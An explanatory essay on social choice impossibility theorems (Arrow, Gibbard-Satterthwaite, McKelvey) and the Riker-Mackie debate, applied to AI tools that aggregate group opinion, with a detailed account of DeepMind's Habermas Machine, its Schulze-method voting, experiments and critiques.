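# AI systems that aggregate the popular will and the impossibility theorems of social choice

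## What the impossibility theorems say about the will of the people

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences or judgements into one collective result. It began in France in the 1780s, when the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed about the best way to vote. It took its modern form in 1951, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of seemingly mild conditions. For most of its history, scholars used the theory to study elections, committees and economic welfare. It now also applies to some AI systems. Developers have built programs that write a statement for a divided group to endorse, and programs that turn public votes into rules for a chatbot. Researchers have also proposed giving every citizen a software agent that votes on the citizen's behalf. Each of these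 systems is meant to find the popular will, which is what a people wants as a whole, as distinct from what each member wants.

An instruction to carry out the people's will on some question, whether given to an official or an AI system, makes sense only if there is such a will, and is usable only if someone can find out what it is. One person can simply be asked, but with a people, one has to ask everybody and then apply an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many individual preferences or judgements into one collective result. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reviews the computational tools for this job and holds that a collective will never appears independently of some procedure. On this view, a tool can offer a reasonable representation of that will, which remains open to challenge. The theorems of social choice provide much of the support for this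 strong claim, but they are easy to overstate.

### Two small elections

Three voters rank options *a*, *b* and *c*. From best to worst, the first ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, the second *b*, *c*, *a*, and the third *c*, *a*, *b*. If they vote on two options at a time, *a* beats *b* by two votes to one, because the first and third voters prefer it. In the same way, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. Theorists call this circular pattern a Condorcet cycle, after the man who described it in 1785. Each voter's preferences are consistent, so an official who served only one of them would know what to choose. An official who serves all three does not, because whichever option the official picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

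Cycles need a special arrangement of opinion, but voting rules can pick different winners even without them. Suppose four of seven voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*; two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*; and one ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Option *a* is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, since four of the seven voters put it first. It also wins under plurality rule, which counts only first places. But it loses under the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot and adds up the points.

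| Option | Points from each of the 4 | Points from each of the 2 | Points from the 1 | First places | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

So *b* wins by 9 points to 8, although both counts use the same honest ballots. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie works through a case with the same structure and 100 voters, and describes the old dispute behind it. Condorcet's supporters argue that *a* beats each rival head to head. Borda's supporters reply that nearly half the voters rank *a* last, and that *b* collects more votes across all its contests than any other option. In the seven-voter case, *b* gets three votes against *a* and six against *c*, nine in all, while *a* gets four against each rival, eight in all. Both sides count correctly but disagree about what makes a collective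 choice good, and the ballots cannot settle that. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation*, which treats these rules as background to training AI on many people's feedback, accordingly calls the choice of rule a value judgement.

Under the Borda rule, the presence of *c* decides which of the other two options wins, even though *c* has no chance of winning itself. Without *c* on the ballot, *a* wins by four to three under either rule. The most disputed question about Arrow's theorem is whether this dependence on *c* counts as a defect.

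### Arrow's theorem and a proof

Earlier writers had taken voting rules one at a time and studied their properties. Arrow started from the properties and asked which rules have them. His framework contains a fixed, finite set of people and a fixed set of options. Each person has a ranking, possibly with ties, that is complete (it compares every pair of options) and transitive (someone who likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and *y* at least as much as *z*, likes *x* at least as much as *z*). An aggregation rule takes a list of such rankings, one per person, and returns a collective comparison of every pair. The rankings carry no information about how strongly anyone prefers anything. In the form that has become standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out, the conditions are these:

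- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible list of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always itself a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every person strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* strictly above *y*.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each person ranks *x* against *y* the same way in two lists, the collective ranking of *x* against *y* is the same for both lists, however much the lists differ elsewhere.
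- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective's strict preferences, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow's theorem is that, with at least three options and at least two people, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting meets four of them but fails social ordering, because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count fails independence. If two of the four voters who rank *a*, *b*, *c* move *c* up into second place, all seven voters still rank *a* and *b* in the same order as before, but the Borda winner changes from *b* to *a*, which now leads *b* by 8 points to 7.

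The theorem also covers rules that nobody has yet thought of, and its proof is short. The proof starts with any rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that it has a dictator. A group of people is called decisive if, for every pair of options, society ranks one above the other whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks.

The argument begins by showing that a group is decisive if it prevails once against united opposition. Suppose that on one occasion society ranks *a* above *b* although only the members of group G prefer *a* and everyone else prefers *b*. By independence, society ranks *a* above *b* whenever opinion on those two options divides in that way. Now suppose there is a third option, *c*. The members of G rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, while everyone else puts *b* first and orders *a* and *c* as they please. Society still ranks *a* above *b*,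 and it ranks *b* above *c* by weak Pareto, since everybody does. Because the collective ranking is transitive, it puts *a* above *c*. Only G's members were required to prefer *a* to *c*, so by independence society ranks *a* above *c* whenever they all do. Similar steps extend the result to every other pair, so G is decisive.

Next, any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose we split such a group into two parts. The first part ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*, the second ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and any people outside the group rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Both parts prefer *b* to *c*, so society ranks *b* above *c*. If society also ranks *a* above *c*, it agrees with the first part against everyone else on that pair, so the first part is decisive. If it does not, it must rank *b* above *a*, which agrees with the second part against everyone else, so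 the second part is decisive. Weak Pareto makes the group of all people decisive, and since their number is finite, we can keep splitting until a single decisive person remains, who is a dictator.

The ballots in the middle of that argument form the Condorcet cycle again, with groups in place of single voters. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved the connection directly in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. They showed that any rule that meets the other four conditions returns, for some list of rankings, a cycle through all the available options, so there is no first, second or last place.

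### False ballots and control of the agenda

Arrow took people's rankings as given, but in practice we have access only to the rankings people report. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about rules that use these reports. Suppose a rule accepts every possible list of rankings, always names exactly one winner, and leaves at least three options able to win. Then the rule is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation, meaning that in some situation a voter can submit a false ranking and get a result they prefer to the one their honest ranking would produce.

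In the seven-voter example, *b* wins by 9 to 8 if all the Borda ballots are honest. If one of the four supporters of *a* falsely puts *c* second, *b* drops to 8 points and ties with *a*, so the lie succeeds if the tie-break favours *a*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives some reasons not to worry too much about this. A manipulator has to know how the others will vote and work out the best false ballot, and for some rules that calculation is too hard to be practical. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. However, the points about information and computing power seem weaker when software agents cast the ballots.

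A chair who sets the order of votes can also steer the result. In the earlier example of three voters in a cycle, if the chair puts *a* against *b* and then the winner against *c*, *a* wins the first round and *c* wins the second. If the chair starts with *b* against *c*, *a* wins in the end, and if the chair starts with *a* against *c*, *b* does. The option held back until last always wins. Since the voters never take the remaining pairwise vote, they may not notice the cycle. If they see what is happening, they can respond by voting strategically. As Mackie points out for the same kind of agenda, the voter who ranks *a*, *b*, *c* can vote for *b* against *a* in the first round. Then *b* wins both rounds, and the voter gets a second choice instead of a third.

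In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved how far this power can reach. He considered options that differ along two or more dimensions, such as the levels of taxes and immigration, with each voter preferring whichever option is closer to a personal ideal point. Unless the ideal points balance so neatly that some option beats or ties every other, a finite series of majority votes leads from any option to any other. A chair who knows the voters' preferences can therefore lead them from any policy to any other if they vote honestly, even to one that every voter likes less than the starting policy. The theorem concerns majority rule itself and does not predict how parliaments behave. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, cites the theorists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks for that caution, and notes that institutions such as committees and fixed procedures may exist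 partly to limit the instability.

### The ways out and what they cost

Dropping any one of Arrow's conditions makes an aggregation rule possible, and so does giving the rule more information than rankings. Few people want to drop weak Pareto or non-dictatorship. Without weak Pareto, for instance, a rule could return a ranking fixed in advance, whatever anybody prefers, and still meet the other four conditions. The proposals that people take seriously relax a different condition or add information.

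One way around the impossibility is to give up unrestricted domain and assume that voters' preferences follow a pattern. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on one line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Preferences over tax rates are a plausible example. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never cycles, and the winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one with as many voters on one side as on the other. With three options on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In the Condorcet cycle, somebody ranks each option last, so the preferences are not single-peaked however the options are arranged. The economist Amartya Sen found that a weaker condition is enough, for instance that every set of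 three options includes one that all the voters agree is not the worst.

Assuming that preferences are single-peaked requires someone to be confident about the shape of opinion before seeing it. Many public questions have more than one dimension, which is where McKelvey's theorem applies, and whether discussion brings people's preferences into line is an empirical matter. Even when a shared dimension protects majority rule from cycles, it does not prove that majority rule is the rule to use. The seven voters' preferences are single-peaked, with *b* in the middle, and the plurality and Borda winners still differ.

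Another way to avoid the impossibility is to use the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. Arrow deliberately ruled this out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains if the strength of each person's preferences is measured separately. With interpersonal comparison, some way of saying that one person's loss is greater than another's gain, several rules meet the remaining conditions, including adding up everyone's welfare and giving priority to the worst off. Suppose the four supporters of *a* would hardly notice if they got *b* instead, while the other three would suffer badly under *a*. Adding up welfare then favours *b*, though it would favour *a* if the intensities were reversed.

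Someone must then set the common scale, which is as much a moral choice as a technical one. A natural proposal is to treat everybody's best outcome as equally good and everybody's worst as equally bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice gives the objection that a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar would count as equally well off when each gets their wish, although one wish costs far more to grant. A seemingly more modest way to collect extra information is to have people grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, and choose the option with the highest median grade. Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, can then all be satisfied, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover this case. But the method depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy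 entry on Arrow's theorem explains that if people's thresholds can differ without limit, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

Most familiar voting methods for three or more options instead give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, and there is a good case for doing so. Mackie argues that Arrow's condition excludes much that is relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would forbid voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from affecting whether the electorate ranked Al Gore above George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. *Aggregation* offers a weaker condition, which the Borda count meets. It requires the collective ranking of two options to stay the same only when every ballot keeps both their order and the number of other options between them.

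Under the Borda count, whoever writes the list of options can affect which one wins. Dowding shows this with a university reception that will serve only one drink. Five guests from the business school rank beer first and coffee second, followed by water, tea, milk and pop. Four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. Coffee gets 40 points and beer 25. The organiser, who would like some alcohol, then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians put them at the very bottom, also below beer. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, though nobody has changed their mind about beer and coffee. The theologians could make coffee win again by falsely reversing their order among the five alcoholic drinks, which would cut beer's score to 45, but they would need to understand what the organiser had done.

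The remaining possibility is to stop asking for a single result. A rule might rank *x* above *y* only where everyone agrees, but it would then leave unranked nearly everything that people argue about. Relaxing the demand for a ranking more gently also turns out badly. Gibbard showed in 1969 that if ties need not be transitive, and Arrow's other demands stand, the rule gives power to a fixed group whose members each hold a veto. One can also report where people agree and disagree without producing a collective ranking. Revel and Pénigaud favour something close to this. They would have AI syntheses reveal common ground and irreconcilable tensions for citizens to reflect on, and they warn against using the output to make binding decisions. That seems a reasonable use, but it leaves the official from the start of this discussion without an instruction, so either somebody else chooses or the status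 quo stands.

### Riker's inference and the replies

The American political scientist William Riker took these theorems to show that the popular will has no meaning. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he attacked what he called populism, which the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* breaks down into the propositions that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. Dowding finds two separate arguments against populism in the book. The first starts from Arrow. Different reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same preferences, and the correct result cannot be measured except by applying some rule, so no result can claim to be the will of the people. The second argument applies even if a community adopts one rule and agrees to call its results the popular will. All rules are open to false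 ballots or to control of the agenda, so nobody can tell from a result whether it reflects what the voters sincerely wanted.

For these reasons, Riker called election results "arbitrary", by which he meant that they need not reflect the voters' real preferences, not that they are random. He thought all that remained of democracy was the power to remove bad rulers, a position he called the liberal view. This view doesn't require a popular will, only that officials who govern badly are more likely to lose their jobs than officials who govern well.

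Mackie's best reply is empirical, and Ingham (2013) calls it the main line of response to Riker. Defenders of Riker's position had collected a dozen or so historical cases of politicians who supposedly manipulated an agenda. Mackie examined each case and concluded that the manipulation did not happen or that the evidence for it was very weak. Mathematical results partly support him. Cycles become probable in large electorates if every possible list of rankings is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Mackie adds that the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner are the same option in most practical circumstances. The historical cases also pose a logical problem for Riker, because identifying manipulation requires knowing what the voters really preferred, which he held that nobody can know.

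Dowding accepts most of Mackie's history but much less of his theory. Even the history has a gap, since Mackie sets aside a well-documented case in which Charles Plott and Michael Levine steered a flying club's decision about which aircraft to buy. The more serious objection is that cycles are rare because parties, money and the law remove nearly all possible candidates before anyone votes, and voting on the few that remain does not reveal what people would have chosen from the full range. Mackie's evidence comes from politics of that kind. It does not obviously carry over to a system that invites thousands of people to write down whatever they think, where the options have not yet been filtered and somebody has to build the filter.

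Sen replies by questioning the premises. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999), he traces the pessimism about social choice to economists' decision in the 1930s to stop comparing one person's utility with another's, after Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that such comparisons had no scientific basis. That left them with only rankings, which hold about as much information as ballots, and Arrow's result follows from having so little information. Sen also thinks people misread impossibility theorems. To justify one particular rule by principles, a theorist adds conditions until only one rule survives, and with one more condition, none does. An impossibility is therefore very close to any full justification of a rule, and finding an impossibility is a normal part of the work. Sen (2014) later wrote that Arrow's theorem had greatly strengthened people's ability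 to reason about collective decisions.

This argument is convincing for a planner who compares the welfare of different groups, where facts about hunger or illness can stand in for strength of preference. It is less convincing for voting, because voters usually supply only a ranking. AI systems fall somewhere between the two. They can take in ratings, comments and long conversations, which contain far more information than a ballot, but they then have to weigh one person's strong words against another's mild ones.

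Riker's conclusion still goes further than his premises allow. Arrow's theorem is about how a rule behaves across all possible lists of rankings, so it does not show that any particular list lacks a popular will. If all seven voters had put *b* first, plurality rule, the Borda count and pairwise majority voting would all have chosen *b*, and it would be unreasonable to deny that the seven wanted it. Riker's premises support only the narrower claim that, when opinion divides in certain ways, the result depends on the rule as well as on the people, and the people's preferences about the options do not determine which rule is right.

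Any AI system that claims to find the popular will can therefore be tested by asking which condition it gives up and who decided that. The test applies to a system that writes prose as well as one that counts votes, because it selects one text from the many it could have written. If a system combines people's rankings of three or more options into a single ranking, Arrow's theorem shows that it must give up at least one condition. If it combines ratings, someone has chosen a scale on which to compare them. It matters who decided because a club that adopts the Borda count does so openly and can vote to abandon it, whereas in software the same decision may be a scoring formula, a threshold or a list of statements drawn up before anyone was asked. Revel and Pénigaud observe that the assumptions behind such tools are rarely explicit.

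## How the Habermas Machine chooses a group statement

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that reads a small group's opinions on a political question and writes a text for the members to endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested it in 2023 and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy centres on reasoned public argument. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) call this text a group statement, which should express what the group agrees on. The system is a convenient first case for the theorems because it chooses the statement by an election with ballots and a known voting rule.

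### From private opinions to one text

A session starts with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of the group, usually five people, gets five minutes to write an opinion in private. The opinions average 65 words. The members never speak to each other. Professional mediators call this arrangement caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each party alone and then proposes something all might accept.

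A large language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words come next, drafts 16 candidate statements from all the members' written opinions. A smaller reward model, trained to predict how highly a person would rate a text, then uses each member's opinion to estimate how much that member would agree with each candidate. The system converts these estimates into a predicted ranking for each member, counts the rankings as ballots using the Schulze method, and keeps only the winning statement.

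*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system repeats the whole procedure until it has four such winners. The real members then rank these four, and a second Schulze count picks one. Each member writes a private critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to draft revised statements, which go through the same two votes. Finally, the members choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

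In each round, the system drafts 64 texts and the members read four of them. They vote on those four themselves, but the system only predicts their votes on the other 60. Revel and Pénigaud call the table of what each person thinks of each statement a "will matrix", and they point out that in systems of this kind a language model both writes the statements and fills in the table.

The choice of statement therefore depends heavily on the reward model, which DeepMind trained on earlier participants' rankings of earlier statements. The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the model that drafts statements has 70 billion. Both are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The reward model still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model without special training for the task. Chinchilla and Gemini 1.5 Pro are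 both old now, so the comparison mainly shows that training on people's rankings helped.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the system's developers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) say that the simulated election contributed more than any other part to the high ratings that groups gave the statements. They compare the reward model's predictions to casting votes, and the Schulze method to counting them. By that comparison, a wrong prediction is like a ballot filled in wrongly on a member's behalf. They warn that errors may affect some people more than others, such as those who write in non-standard English, and suggest showing members the predictions so that they can correct them.

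### The 2022 version, which added up scores

An earlier version of the system counted something different. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also collected opinions, drafted 16 candidates and predicted each member's agreement. But they kept the predictions as numbers and assumed that one person's number means the same as another's. They combined the numbers with a social welfare function, a formula that turns the welfare of individuals into one figure for the group. Theirs had an adjustable setting, α:

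$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here *n* is the number of members and *u*ᵢ is the predicted agreement of member *i*. With α at 0, the formula gives the plain average, which is the utilitarian choice. As α rises, low scores count for more, and at infinity only the lowest score counts. The researchers call that extreme Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the geometric mean, which ranks statements by the product of the scores, replaces it there.

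These settings can rank candidates differently, so in theory the choice of α determines whether four enthusiasts can override one firm opponent. Suppose five members have predicted scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 for one candidate, and 5 each for another. The first candidate has the higher average, 5.8 to 5, but the second has the higher product, 3,125 to 2,401, and the higher minimum, 5 to 1.

Changing the function made no reliable difference with real groups. In a test described in their appendix, Bakker and colleagues had the system pick statements by the average, the product or the lowest of the members' scores, then asked the groups to rate the results. Statements picked for the highest average should have received the highest average rating, and likewise for the other two functions, but none showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, statements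 picked for the highest average pleased the least satisfied member more than statements picked to please that member did, the opposite of what was expected.

The researchers attribute this to statements with high average agreement also tending to raise the lowest score, so that the three functions favoured much the same texts. Another possibility is that sixteen drafts by one model from the same few opinions are too alike for the choice of rule to matter, or that the predictions are too rough to distinguish them. The result suggests that the range of drafts can limit what any rule achieves. It comes from small British groups and questions that staff had vetted, so the choice of rule could still matter elsewhere.

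Selecting among drafts did raise the share of rounds in which the system found a statement that everybody at least somewhat agreed with, from 31.9% to 40.8% on questions where the members began on different sides. Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements depended on the particular group's opinions by secretly leaving some members' opinions out. Those members agreed with the result less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, although they rated its quality about as highly as the others did.

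The 2022 version added up scores, so it avoided Arrow's theorem through interpersonal comparison, as Sen recommends. The 2024 version gives up this comparison because, as Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper, weighing the strength of one person's preference directly against another's is questionable, and adding scores may reward people who exaggerate. The newer system still scores each candidate statement for each member, but it passes only the resulting rankings to a voting rule, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

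### The Schulze method and a missing candidate

The Schulze method, which Markus Schulze published in its standard form in 2011, starts from head-to-head majorities. If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of wins. A chain from *x* to *y* is a sequence of options, starting with *x* and ending with *y*, in which a majority prefers each option to the next. Its strength is that of its weakest win. Option *x* finishes above *y* if the strongest chain from *x* to *y* is stronger than the strongest chain from *y* to *x*.

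Suppose nine people rank three candidate statements. Four rank them *a*, *b*, *c*; three rank them *b*, *c*, *a*; and two rank them *c*, *a*, *b*.

| Pair | Head-to-head result | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | *a* wins 6–3 | *a* to *b*: 6 | *b* to *a*, through *c*: 5 |
| *b* and *c* | *b* wins 7–2 | *b* to *c*: 7 | *c* to *b*, through *a*: 5 |
| *a* and *c* | *c* wins 5–4 | *a* to *c*, through *b*: 6 | *c* to *a*: 5 |

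The Schulze method picks *a*, even though five of the nine people prefer *c* to it. This is defensible because some majority has to lose in a cycle, and the majority against *a* is the narrowest. But if the language model had never drafted *b*, *c* would have beaten *a* by 5 to 4 and become the group statement, with the same people and the same rule. The choice between *a* and *c* therefore depends on whether the pool includes *b*, even though *b* does not win.

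Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out this dependence. Strictly, Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and changes the ballots, and the Schulze method fails that version too. If all nine people move *b* to the bottom and keep their order of *a* and *c*, *c* beats both of the others and wins. By Arrow's theorem, the method must fail at least one of his conditions, and with a tie-break in place it meets all of them except independence. The same pattern occurs in a group of five. If two people hold the first ranking above, two hold the second and one holds the third, *a* and *b* tie for first place, but *c* wins if *b* is removed.

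Holding the election in two stages adds a second way for chance to affect the result. If one text would beat each of the 63 others and the predictions are right, it still wins its batch of 16 and then the final. If majority preferences form a cycle, the result can depend on which texts share a batch, much as it depends on the order of votes when a chair sets the agenda, except that the batches are random.

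DeepMind chose the Schulze method for a property called independence of clones. A language model that drafts 16 statements from the same opinions is likely to produce several that say nearly the same thing. Under plurality rule, these near-copies would split their supporters' votes and let a less popular statement win. Under the Borda count, extra copies can help, as the added drinks helped beer to beat coffee at the university reception. They do not help under the Schulze method. Beer wins whether or not the organiser adds the other drinks, because five of the nine guests prefer it to coffee.

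Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method is inherently majoritarian. The same example illustrates this, since the four teetotallers lose either way. If more than half of the voters rank some set of statements above all the rest, one of those statements wins, however strongly the other voters object. Chooi and colleagues imagine a pool of 99 neutral statements, which the voters regard as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it is guaranteed to win, because independence of clones makes the 99 count for no more than one. They add that independence of clones covers only exact clones, so near-copies that people rank a little differently can still change the outcome. They propose a replacement that guarantees minorities a say.

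Invented examples can't show how often the pool decides a real result. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) provides some evidence from simulated tests of the machine with pools of 1 to 50 candidates, which found no clear improvement as the pool grew. In one series, on a measure where lower is better, the score was 15.54 with one candidate, 19.61 with twenty and 15.55 with fifty. The tests used language models in place of people, and their results seem to conflict with DeepMind's finding that selection matters a great deal. This may be because DeepMind's reward model had learned from real rankings, or because fifty drafts from one source contain hardly more variety than five. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that the original system's only safeguard for variety was a ban on exact duplicates, and that voters can feel poorly represented by the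 slate even if the count is fair.

### What the experiments found

The 2023 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of them from an online crowdsourcing platform. Only the 200 people in a separate virtual citizens' assembly matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for public deliberation, mistakenly describes all the participants as a representative sample.

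The result that drew the most attention compares the machine with human mediators. Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The researchers trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for each statement that the group liked best, which could raise their pay by about half. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate group of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summed up the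 opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People may prefer whatever they have worked on longest, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everybody wrote critiques but the system generated some of the new statements without using them. Members ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't.

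Groups also became less divided on average. Before and after each session, members said how much they agreed with a simple position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers scored each group by subtracting the percentage on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and an evenly divided group scores zero. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

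In a comparison set of 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, and their score did not change. The statement therefore seems to bring people together in a way that learning what the others think does not. This effect may not be specific to AI, because an exploratory analysis found that groups converged to a similar degree in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. In 60.3% of rounds, participants reported no change of view. Shifts in view tended to favour the initial majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, depending on the set of groups, while the initial minority grew in 20% to 26%.

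To measure the influence of minorities, the researchers turned every opinion and statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and located each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce the group statement's position on that line. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first round. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. This counts against the fear that the machine just restates the majority's opinion. But Chooi and colleagues point out that the weight is an average, which guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group. It also measures only which side a statement leans towards, and a minority may care more about whether the statement includes its reasons.

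The virtual citizens' assembly met online for an hour a week over three weeks, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. Every group discussed the same nine questions. Afterwards, the share who wanted fewer people in prison had risen from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers had risen from 39% to 51%. There were weaker shifts on three other questions, and opinion on Brexit did not change.

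When separate groups all drift the same way, the system may be pushing them. The researchers checked whether groups moved towards agreement more when their statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This is only partly reassuring, because they measured which side a statement took, not how persuasive it was.

### The choices that come before the vote

The machine's voting rule is public and anyone can criticise it. The designers (the people who choose a system's questions, participants, options, aggregation rule and thresholds) made other decisions that shaped the result before any participant wrote anything.

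- **Questions.** For the 2022 version, staff wrote 152 sample questions and a language model produced 3,500 more in the same style. The 2024 version began with 175 samples and 10,000 generated questions.
- **Filtering.** In 2022, staff removed 578 of the 3,500 questions, for any of seven reasons. Some reasons were practical, such as jargon or a false assumption. Others required political judgement: staff excluded questions that they felt might provoke extremist views, and questions too broad or too specific for reasonable disagreement. Vetting in 2024 left about 5,500 questions.
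- **Raters.** In 2022, participants rated each statement twice. When it came to training, Bakker and colleagues used the ratings of only the 1,028 people out of 1,524 whose two sets of answers were consistent enough. This is a sensible check on attention, but it also means that the reward model learned from two thirds of the participants.
- **Pool size.** The 2024 system drafted 16 candidates at a time and showed people four winners. The developers' 2026 description mentions 32 candidates as an example, so the number is a setting that an operator can change.
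- **Aggregation rule.** The researchers moved from average scores to Schulze rankings between the two versions. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe the rule as a lever that could, for instance, amplify minority voices.
- **Goal.** The reward model predicts agreement, so the system searches for the text that the members will endorse. It has no score for how well a text describes a disagreement.

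In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), the political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández considers the last of these the most important and argues that DeepMind built a narrow idea of democracy into the machine and presented it as neutral. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and in 2022 he called consensus "unattainable". The machine, by contrast, succeeds only if it delivers an agreed text, and its process cannot end with a finding that the parties are irreconcilable. The article also objects that the members never give each other reasons. They write and rate while a program does the rest, so when somebody's opinion changes, no fellow citizen has persuaded them.

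Palomo Hernández says that the machine follows a utilitarian logic and picks the statement with the highest average agreement. That is true of the 2022 version, but the later one counts rankings. The complaint that a language model and a few employees set the political agenda fairly describes the experiments, but, as Palomo Hernández concedes, a group could use the same tool on its own questions. Palomo Hernández also says that DeepMind's publications do not explain what counts as extremist or discriminatory. The 2022 appendix partly explains this by listing protected characteristics such as age, disability, race and religion, though staff still had to judge each case. The analysis relies on what DeepMind has published because the author could not observe the tool in independent use.

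The objection about agreement is harder to dismiss. Tessler and colleagues anticipated it in 2024, arguing that a group statement need not express a single view. It can set out a range of opinions, and people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. But the researchers measured endorsement by asking participants whether they personally agreed with the statement, and the reward model predicts agreement. A careful account of why the group is divided can still win if people agree with it, though the scoring gives it no advantage over a bland statement that nobody objects to.

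In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues set a much lower standard for the output than the developers had before. They define common ground, using a concept from linguistics, as the propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe them. It could be a list of shared values, an agenda that records agreement on one point and disagreement on another, or even a shared sense that the outcome was fair. By this definition, a group statement falls short of the popular will, because people can accept a text as a starting point without wanting what it recommends. Tessler and colleagues say that the system should not produce binding policies on its own. They see its texts as proposals for people to criticise, revise and then approve or reject, and suggest using it in online forums, deliberative polls, school boards and neighbourhood associations.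 More speculatively, they mention political parties negotiating over the wording of a law.

This answers, at least in intention, the charge that the machine treats its result as final, and it is close to the use that Revel and Pénigaud recommend. If a statement only opens a discussion, it matters less that an unseen draft might have changed the winner, because the group can still reject the text or ask for another. It matters much more in a negotiation over a law, where people are trying to settle the text itself.

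Later work has mostly tried to enlarge the design or make it more accountable. The experiments used groups of no more than five. For larger numbers, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process among clusters of tables. People could inspect the statement at every level, but a majoritarian count at each level could eliminate a view that four people in ten hold at every table. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform that applies the idea with AI delegates in place of the human participants. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes keeping people in charge and letting them challenge the text clause by clause. To check whether someone's opinion shaped a clause, the system would remove that opinion, rewrite the clause and check what changed. This design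 still needs testing with real groups.

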